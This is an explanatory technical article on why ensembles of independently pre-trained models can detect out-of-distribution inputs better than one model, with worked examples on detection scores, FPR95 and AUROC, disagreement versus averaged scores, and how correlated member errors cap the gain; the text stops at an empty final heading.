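# Why ensembles of independently pre-trained models can detect distribution shift better than one model, and when shared features reduce the gain

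## Distribution shift, detection scores and ensembles

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike a model's training data. A classifier trained only to name dishes will label any picture as a dish, because it has no other labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example: people upload selfies to a food classifier, and a trustworthy system should reject them. The detector, the part of the system that rejects such inputs, can use one model or an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, called its members. Ensembles often detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single model does, and the size of the gain depends on what the members have in common.

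### Kinds of shift

The training data are pairs of an input X and a label Y, with a joint probability distribution P(X, Y). Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses a stricter definition, in which a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none.

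The distribution can change in two ways. Under a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy images, scans from another hospital's machines, and cartoons in place of photographs. Under a semantic shift, new classes appear. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may receive an image of an airplane, which it has no correct label for.

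Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because the classifier should still answer "dog". *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts corrupted and restyled images among the shifts to detect. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to keep their predictions the same under such changes, which makes those predictions a poor way to detect them. A hospital might still want a warning about a new scanner. The standard benchmarks for image classifiers test only for new classes, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a detector would notice the scanner.

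Benchmarks also sort OOD inputs into near and far. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover much of the visible world, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous. They instead grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard to detect".

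### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a detection score from a model's output or features and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Detection is therefore a yes-or-no classification problem, separate from naming the object in the picture. From here on, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, though many papers use the opposite sign. Engineers don't know the OOD inputs in advance, so they set the threshold on ID data, commonly at the level that accepts 95% of it.

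Five detection scores are common. In their formulas, zⱼ is the logit for class j, the network's raw output for that class, and pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) is the softmax probability of class j. The vector h contains the network's features, the values in the layer just before the logits.

- Maximum softmax probability: −maxⱼ pⱼ. The less probable the favourite class, the higher the score.
- Entropy: −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes.
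- Energy: −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
- Mahalanobis distance: minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the average feature vector of class j and S the covariance of the features around those averages. It is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction.
- k-nearest-neighbour distance: the distance from h to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data.

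Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the first of these as a simple baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They reported that their digit classifier gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%. That is absurd as a measure of confidence, but a detector needs only the ranking. Real digits mostly got even higher values, and the score ranked digits above noise about 90% of the time.

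However, softmax discards useful information about the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10 (0.88 and 0.12), because only the differences matter, but their energies are −2.13 and −12.13. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score for this reason in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

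No detection score works best in every case. *Open Horizons* (2025) reports that the energy score was the most consistent across three networks, and that the two distance scores did badly on two convolutional networks but very well on the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Comparisons between an ensemble and a single model are therefore most informative when both use the same score.

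### FPR95 and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives 20 ID inputs the scores 1, 2, ..., 20, and five OOD inputs the scores 10.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%. It also wrongly accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those at 10.5 and 18.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, which is 40% here. A lower FPR95 is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The OOD input at 10.5 scores higher than 10 ID inputs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 88 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an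 FPR95 of about 95%.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank detection scores differently because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it over all thresholds. On a test set of textures, Liu and colleagues found that replacing maximum softmax probability with energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

Authors in this field usually treat ID inputs as the positives when they report the false positive rate (FPR). A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector misses, though most people would expect the term to mean a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positives, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Their FPR at 95% is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, the detector would have to catch all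 five OOD inputs, which takes a threshold of 10.5 and flags ten of the 20 ID inputs, so the FPR is 50% instead of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that authors on both sides cite one another without making clear which definition they use. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the positives doesn't change AUROC.

Faulty test sets are a further source of error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the sample from Places, a collection of scenes, and 25.6% of the sample from Textures, but only 2.5% of the sample from a set of plant photographs. One picture of a flying fox had oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted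 as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection. Such images inflate FPR95 and can make the better model score worse, so a small difference on Places is weak evidence.

### Encoders, heads and pre-training

A neural classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a head, often a single linear layer, which turns the features into logits. Pre-training is a long first round of training, usually on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues training on data for the target task. It either adjusts the whole network or, in the variant called linear probing, fits a new head while the encoder stays frozen. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights.

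The detection literature uses "pre-trained" loosely for any network that has finished training, as when Liu and colleagues refer to a CIFAR-10 pre-trained network. For an ensemble, it matters where the members' weights came from, so two models are independently pre-trained if neither inherits weights from the other or from a common predecessor. This definition includes models trained from scratch, even on the same images, but excludes members of a fine-tuned ensemble, which start from one pre-trained model and differ only in later training.

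Whether models share a pre-trained encoder matters because the encoder determines which differences between inputs a detector can use. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs. A different head would not have helped, because logits and any scores based on them are computed from the features and cannot recover a distinction the features lack.

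Ordinary training tends to make this worse. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a classifier compresses the features of each class towards a single centre. This improves accuracy but makes the features less varied, and OOD inputs can also end up close to a class centre.

### Degrees of independence

An ensemble can average its members' class probabilities or their detection scores. It can also score inputs by how much its members disagree, often measured by mutual information. With any of these methods, the result depends on how the members differ, and "independently pre-trained" covers a wide range of differences.

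The smallest change is a new random seed. Members of a seed ensemble share their data, architecture and objective, and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built theirs from five ResNet-50s, a standard image network, with seeds 1 to 5. A slightly larger change is to train each member on its own sample from the same source, so that a rare kind of image may reach one member and not another.

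A new architecture changes which patterns a network learns easily, and a new objective changes what the encoder learns to retain. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) used both kinds of difference for CIFAR-10. Six of its seven models are ordinary classifiers of various designs and depths, and the seventh was trained with a contrastive objective, which compares examples with one another.

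The largest difference is a new data source. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the predictions of a classifier trained on the task's own images, a linear probe on CLIP, and CLIP itself, which compares an image with the class names. This is a heterogeneous ensemble, meaning that its members differ in pre-training data, objective or architecture. But two of its three members use the same CLIP image encoder, so counting members can overstate the number of independent models.

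This ordering is a rule of thumb based on how much of the training the members share, and a seemingly small change in training can matter a lot. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training method. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard model (76.19%) and then declined slightly, and each score's performance depended on the training method. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) likewise found that accuracy is a poor guide to detection across architectures and pre-training data. Neither result shows whether the models err on different inputs, since two detectors with very different FPR95 values may still fail on the same hard images.

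Independent training does not guarantee independent errors. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, retrained with a new seed, still has no reason to learn what separates dogs from cats. Xue and colleagues' proof that their ensemble keeps accepting enough ID inputs assumes that the members' scores are independent. This can hold if the models learn completely different features, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that models in practice may extract related ones. Shared features are properties of the input that several members represent in the same way, including properties they all leave out. A common miss is an OOD input that every member accepts.

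An ensemble of independently pre-trained models can detect distribution shift better than one model because one member may flag an unfamiliar input that another accepts. This requires the members to make errors on different inputs. The more they rely on shared features, the more often they miss the same inputs, and the less an additional member contributes.

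## Disagreement and complementary errors as explanations of the gain

Researchers give two explanations, which they often conflate, for why several models detect unfamiliar inputs better than one. In the disagreement explanation, the training data constrain every member's predictions on familiar inputs, but nothing forces the members to agree on inputs far from those data. The spread of their predictions then shows how unfamiliar an input is. In the complementary-error explanation, the members miss different inputs, so a high detection score from one can make up for a low score from another.

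The two explanations imply different detection scores. If disagreement is the signal, an engineer should measure how far apart the members' predictions are. If the gain comes from complementary errors, the engineer should compute an ordinary detection score for each member and average the results, regardless of which classes the members predict. Comparing the two scores on the same ensemble therefore tests the explanations.

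### The origin of the disagreement score

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the deep ensemble, now the standard seed ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks, and they recommended using five. When they trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, so the ensemble became less confident about inputs for which it had no correct label. They got similar results when they trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

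They also sorted the letters by disagreement. The members agreed most on "I", which looks like the digit 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. This fits the disagreement explanation but shows a weakness, since an unfamiliar input that resembles a training class produces little disagreement. They only inspected examples of this, and their main tests on unknown classes used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes disagreement with each member's own uncertainty.

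### Average entropy and mutual information

The two parts of that mixture can be separated exactly. Let pₘ be the class probabilities from member m, M the number of members, p̄ the average of their probabilities, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the ensemble entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy, which measures how unsure the members are individually. The last term, I, is the mutual information, which measures their disagreement:

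I = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another, so I is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. I is also the information that the choice of member gives about the predicted label, which is where its name comes from. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of these divergences, which ranks inputs in the same order as their mean.

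With two members and two classes, the values in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) are:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average entropy | Mutual information | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.193 | 0.568 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

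Mutual information is about 0.64 when two members confidently contradict each other and zero when both are completely unsure, because their predictions are then identical. A detector that uses only mutual information would accept the second input, and one that uses only average entropy would accept the first. Ensemble entropy is 0.693 for both. When both members confidently name the same wrong class, all three scores are low, so a detector using any of them would miss the input.

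Many papers call average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning noise or ambiguity in the data, and mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning the model's lack of knowledge. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives the usual argument for preferring mutual information. If the training data are noisy, familiar inputs have high entropy too, but mutual information excludes that noise.

Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label get much higher uncertainty scores than other ID images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. If every ensemble member divides its probability between the same two objects in the same way, mutual information is zero and the detector correctly accepts the photograph. But it also accepts any unfamiliar input that leaves all the members unsure in the same way.

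### A test on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis measured both sides of this trade-off with their five ResNet-50s. They trained the networks on 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200) and tested them on nine OOD sets. Near-ImageNet-200 contains similar ImageNet classes from outside those 200. Five other sets come from Caltech, Open Images, iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because a trained network had classified them confidently. The remaining three are microscope images of colorectal cancer, colonoscopy video frames, and random noise.

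The table gives their results in percent. The single-model rows are averages over the five members, and the means cover all nine sets.

| Score | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC | FPR95 on Near-ImageNet-200 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single model | 62.1 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Averaged entropy | 57.5 | 88.1 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble entropy | 58.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Mutual information | 78.8 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
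| Energy, single model | 47.7 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Averaged energy | 43.4 | 90.2 | 80.5 | 40.1 |

The results favour the complementary-error explanation. Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, by about 17 points of FPR95 on average and 31 points on iNaturalist. Averaging the members' individual scores lowered FPR95 by 4.6 points for entropy and 4.3 for energy. Ensemble entropy, which adds disagreement to the averaged entropy, was no better on average than the averaged entropy.

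The evidence is indirect, though, because Xia and Bouganis infer from the benefit of averaging that the members make different detection errors. They do not report how often the members miss the same image.

The gains from averaging were also modest. Switching one network from entropy to energy improved mean FPR95 by 14.4 points, about three times as much as adding four more networks. A single model with energy easily beat five models with averaged entropy. On Near-ImageNet-200, averaging gained only about two points, and every score still had an FPR95 above 80%.

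### Why mutual information failed, and why ImageNet-O was an exception

On most of these sets, each member's predictions had high entropy on the OOD images, which limits how much the members can disagree. With K classes, ensemble entropy cannot exceed log K, so mutual information cannot exceed log K minus the average entropy. If every member spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, the average entropy is log K and the mutual information is zero. Xia and Bouganis say that mutual information fails because average entropy works well.

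A second limit is that the choice among M members carries at most log M nats of information, so mutual information can reach at most 1.61 nats with five members, while entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30 nats. Xia and Bouganis observed that mutual information varied much less than average entropy, which explains why ensemble entropy and average entropy gave similar results.

Disagreement could still supplement average entropy if OOD images produced more of it than ID images with the same average entropy. Xia and Bouganis checked this on three OOD sets. On two of them, mutual information at a given average entropy had nearly the same distribution for ID and OOD images. On the third, Textures, it was slightly higher for OOD images, and ensemble entropy beat average entropy on that set.

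ImageNet-O was the exception, the set on which mutual information did best. Its makers selected images that a network classified confidently, so the set lacks the images that high entropy would easily catch. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their ensemble members were also confident on these images, which left room for their predictions to disagree. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic above. If it is right, disagreement is most useful for inputs that ordinary scores miss. ImageNet-O still remained difficult, as ensemble entropy, which includes the disagreement, had an FPR95 of 77.5%, compared with 80.2% for single-model entropy.

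### What Jensen's inequality proves

Xia and Bouganis also give a short mathematical argument for complementary errors. They turn a detection score U into a probability that the input is OOD, P(OOD | x) = aU(x) + b, with a and b chosen so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Averaging the scores is then the same as averaging these probabilities. The log loss on an input is −log P, where P is the probability given to the correct answer, ID or OOD. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

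−log((1/M) Σₘ Pₘ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−log Pₘ)

The log loss of the averaged detector is never higher than the average log loss of its members. Suppose two members give an OOD input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being OOD. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with an average of 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693, which is lower than the members' average but much higher than the first member's loss.

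The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the complementary-error explanation needs. It does not show that an ensemble beats its best member. It also says nothing about FPR95, which depends on how the detector ranks inputs. Averaging can in fact make FPR95 worse, as a small example shows:

| | Probability of OOD for an ID input | Probability of OOD for an OOD input | Log loss | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
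| Member A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Member B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 100% |
| Average of A and B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 100% |

The averaged detector's log loss of 0.92 is below the members' average of 1.33, as the inequality requires. But the detector ranks the two inputs in the wrong order, although member A ranked them correctly, and its FPR95 is worse than the members' average of 50%.

Xia and Bouganis's results include a mild case of this on random noise, where ensemble entropy had an FPR95 of 65.8% and the members averaged 64.8%, so at least one member beat the ensemble. The inequality does not strictly apply to ensemble entropy, which is not a plain average of the members' scores. The case for complementary errors therefore rests more on the measured gains than on the proof. How large those gains can be depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

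Jensen's inequality also underlies mutual information. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that measures of this type equal the gap between the inequality's two sides, here applied to the members' class probabilities. Xia and Bouganis apply it to the decision "ID or OOD" instead. Two members that confidently predict different classes can therefore both accept the input. Two members can also predict the same class with such different confidence that one accepts the input and the other flags it. Only this second kind of difference makes their detection errors complementary.

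### Disagreement on corrupted brain scans

An August 2026 study of brain tumours is more favourable to disagreement. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) used three random seeds to train nnU-Net, a standard medical imaging network, to outline tumours in MRI scans. They then degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, a change of contrast, or a bias field (a gradual distortion of brightness across the image), none of which changed the correct outlines. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities at each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel).

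Disagreement rose by 31% under the strongest blur and by 23% under the strongest bias field. Under that bias field, a single model's uncertainty rose by only about 5%, even though its calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, grew by about a quarter. Disagreement therefore reflected the loss of reliability more strongly than the model's own uncertainty did.

However, these percentages describe a rise in an average. Shet and colleagues do not report an FPR95 or AUROC for telling degraded scans from clean ones. They report AUROC only for finding wrongly labelled voxels within a scan, and it fell slightly under corruption, from about 0.87 to 0.86.

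Detection depends on how much a score varies among clean scans as well as how much it rises under corruption, so the score with the larger rise may not detect corruption better. Suppose that disagreement and single-model uncertainty are both normally distributed with a mean of 1 on clean scans, and that corruption raises their means without changing their spread. If disagreement has a standard deviation of 1, a 31% rise would give an AUROC of only 0.59, while a 5% rise in single-model uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give 0.76.

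The same thing happens with real data, though the effect is smaller. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a test of a five-member ensemble, built for the records of intensive-care patients, on the records of newborns. A disagreement score based on variance was on average 2.72 times as high for newborns as for the original patients, and mutual information was 2.32 times as high. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.750 and 0.752. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.701, so here disagreement did better in an actual detection test, though not against averaged entropy.

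*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that the mutual information of an ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 images. That ratio alone does not show how well mutual information separates the two sets.

### Whether the shift or the task explains the difference

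The kind of shift could explain the conflict, because the corrupted scans are a covariate shift, while Xia and Bouganis tested new classes. A blurred tumour still belongs to a known class, so each member can stay confident even when the members' outlines differ slightly. Every member is more likely to have low confidence on an unknown object.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. ImageNet-O also consists of new classes, and mutual information did best there. Covariate shift also does not always produce disagreement. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found this with tabular data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They created a shift by removing all training rows with extreme values in two influential columns, then trained ensembles of ten small networks on the rest.

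For numerical predictions, the ensemble's variance splits, as entropy does, into the average variance its members predict and the variance between their predictions. On California house prices, the shift raised the variance between predictions from 0.001 to 0.386, while the average predicted variance rose only from 0.010 to 0.031. On a diabetes progression dataset, the same procedure changed almost nothing. Disagreement rose substantially on one of three classification datasets and little or not at all on the other two.

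The type of task also affects how much members can disagree. In regression, their predictions can differ by any amount, however certain each member is. In classification, high average entropy keeps mutual information low. This difference helps explain how disagreement could grow so much on the house prices, but it does not explain the brain scan results, because labelling voxels is also classification.

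A better explanation for the results on the scans and ImageNet-O is that each member stayed confident. When an unfamiliar input makes each member unsure, the input can be detected from their averaged scores, and disagreement adds little. Disagreement can help more when the members give different answers with confidence, because their individual scores then don't show that the input is unfamiliar. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments. None of these studies tested it directly by comparing averaged entropy with mutual information on one ensemble under both kinds of shift.

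Other recent results that seem to favour disagreement only compare disagreement measures with one another, so they do not contradict Xia and Bouganis. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that mutual information was the best of three disagreement measures for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.872 on three OOD sets. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports the same ranking for ImageNet and for a set of food photographs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

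Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, did compare mutual information with a single-model baseline. Using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, they found that the ensemble's mutual information clearly beat the baseline on far-OOD images, which seems to contradict Xia and Bouganis's result. Yet mutual information performed almost equally well in both studies, with an AUROC on iNaturalist of 81.5% in *probly* and 82.0% in Xia and Bouganis. The single-model scores differed more. Averaged over iNaturalist and Textures, mutual information in *probly* reached 82.0% and the baseline was clearly lower, while Xia and Bouganis's single-model entropy averaged 89.2% on images from the same two collections. Their networks had only 200 classes to learn, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a weak single-model baseline can make disagreement look better than it is.

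The newer study also tested a cruder measure, which is zero whenever all members give the highest probability to the same class. With this measure, AUROC fell to 75.3% on iNaturalist, and from 90.1% to 79.9% for the CIFAR-10 ensemble tested on CIFAR-100 images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues explain that the members agree on the most likely class for most inputs, both ID and OOD. So even on unfamiliar inputs, the useful differences between members of a seed ensemble are usually in how much probability they give that class and the alternatives.

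Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to disagreement as a signal. They argue that with unlimited training data, uncertainty about the right model would disappear, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment, detection worsened as they added ID data. However, they used a Bayesian approximation that varied only the last layer of one network, so the result may not carry over to separately trained networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates uncertainty due to randomness in training from uncertainty due to the particular data the model received. Seed ensembles capture only the first part, though it appears to be the larger one. Members trained on different data can also differ in the second part.

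## How correlated errors limit an ensemble

Averaging detection scores works because the members' random errors partly cancel, but errors that all the members share remain and limit the ensemble's gain.

### The variance of an averaged score

Take a group of inputs of one kind, either all ID or all OOD. Suppose that each of M members gives this group scores with variance σ², and that any two members' scores have correlation ρ, and so covariance ρσ². The variance of the summed scores is the total of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances. The average is the sum divided by M, which divides the variance by M²:

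Var(average) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

If the members err independently (ρ = 0), the variance is σ²/M and falls towards zero as M grows. If their scores always move together (ρ = 1), the variance stays at σ² and the extra members don't help. The formula is equivalent to ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so for values of ρ between 0 and 1 the variance falls towards ρσ².

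*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a paper on combining language models, writes equally correlated errors in a form that explains this floor:

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

Here Zⱼ is member j's error, scaled to unit variance, U is a random component common to all members, and ξⱼ is noise specific to member j. Averaging cancels the ξⱼ terms but leaves √ρ U, which has variance ρ. In a detector, U could come from a cluttered background that raises every network's score for a familiar object.

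The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance:

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

If the members' errors have correlation ρ, an ensemble of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent members. That limit is two members at a correlation of 0.5 and five at 0.2.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh) derived the factor (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M for classifiers. In that analysis, noise shifts a classifier's decision boundary away from the best position, and the expected extra error is proportional to the variance of the shift. Averaging the classifiers multiplies this extra error by the factor, but does not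 reduce a bias that all the classifiers share. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same factor to OOD detectors that average their members' features.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose a member's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. A threshold of 1.645 accepts the 95% of ID inputs that score below it, but also accepts Φ(1.645 − 2) ≈ 36% of OOD inputs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

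Averaging leaves the two means at 0 and 2 but narrows the spread around them. Measured in the new standard deviations, the separation grows from 2 to 2√M_eff, so

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − 2√M_eff)

Five members with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.67 and a separation of 2.58, which gives an FPR95 of 17%. The table shows other cases.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
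| 1 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 17.4% | 25.3% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| 10 | below 0.1% | 1.6% | 14.6% | 32.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.2% | 11.8% | 32.2% |

Two members with independent errors do as well as an unlimited number of members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited ensemble lowers FPR95 by only four points.

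Most of the gain also comes from the first few extra members. At ρ = 0.5, the first four lower FPR95 by about 19 points, and all later ones together by less than six. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, tested ensembles on 23 datasets and found a similar pattern for ordinary classification, with most of the reduction in error coming from the first few classifiers. The exception was boosted decision trees, where each new tree's training emphasizes the examples that earlier trees misclassified, and large gains continued up to about 25 trees.

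The correlation in these formulas is measured within ID inputs and within OOD inputs, not across a mixture of the two. Any two competent detectors give OOD inputs higher scores, so their scores correlate on a mixture even if their errors are independent. In the Gaussian example, two independent members would have a correlation of 0.5 on a half-and-half mixture. Using that value in the formula would wrongly imply that an ensemble of any size could provide no more information than two independent members.

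### Effective numbers in practice

On other tasks, the effective number can be much smaller than the actual number of models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judge which of two answers is better. Among ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the effective number was only 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was 1.4. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

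*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unknown quantities. Across 15 models, the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme questions. When a single model answered the same questions repeatedly, the errors left after subtracting each question's average had a correlation close to zero. This matches the error model above, in which all answers to a question share an error and each has independent noise, so asking the same model again reduces only the noise.

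*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) discusses an ensemble of 28 COVID-19 forecasting models whose error was 34% lower than a simple baseline's. The median member's error was 13% lower. The paper calculates that the ensemble would have improved on the baseline by 97% if the errors had been uncorrelated, which corresponds to dividing the error by 28. But averaging 28 uncorrelated errors divides their variance by 28 and their typical size by only √28, or about 5.3. The improvement would then be about 84%, still far more than the 34% observed. If the models were unbiased and equally good, the observed result would imply a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, making the ensemble equivalent to about 1.7 independent models.

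### Common misses that the average correlation hides

The effective number depends only on an average correlation, but ensembles with the same average can fail in different ways. In the earlier Gaussian example with independent members, if no member responds to anything unusual in 10% of the OOD inputs, every member scores those inputs like ID inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs therefore also accepts 95% of those OOD inputs, which adds 9.5 percentage points to FPR95. FPR95 is 42% for a single model and 9.7% for an ensemble of five, and adding more members with the same gap cannot lower it below 9.5%.

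Now suppose each member instead fails to respond to its own random 10% of the OOD inputs. A single model still has an FPR95 of 42%, but an ensemble of five reaches 2.5%. The only difference between the two cases is how much the members' failures overlap.

Measuring the correlation between members does little to reveal this problem. On ID data, which is all an engineer normally has, it is zero in both cases. On OOD data, the shared gap raises it to about 0.26. Even with that value, the Gaussian formula predicts an FPR95 of 1.2% for an ensemble of unlimited size, while the true value is 9.5%.

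Different patterns of errors can have the same pairwise correlation. In both columns of the table, three members each miss three of 20 OOD inputs, and each pair of members has exactly one miss in common, so the correlation between any two members' misses is 0.22.

| OOD inputs | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three members | 1 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 3 |
| Missed by exactly one | 6 | 3 |
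| Missed by none | 13 | 14 |

Whether ensemble A or ensemble B does worse depends on how the detector combines its members' outputs. If it flags an input whenever any member does, A misses one OOD input and B misses none. If it follows the majority, A still misses one but B misses three. Hossain and colleagues likewise found in tests of language models that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

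*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model of dependence in which adding members never eliminates shared misses. With probability ρ, all members are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. If each member misses 36% of OOD inputs and ρ is 0.2, the share that every member misses is at least 0.2 × 36% = 7.2%, however large the ensemble. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, this share keeps falling as members are added, unless ρ is 1.

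### When a weak member makes the ensemble worse

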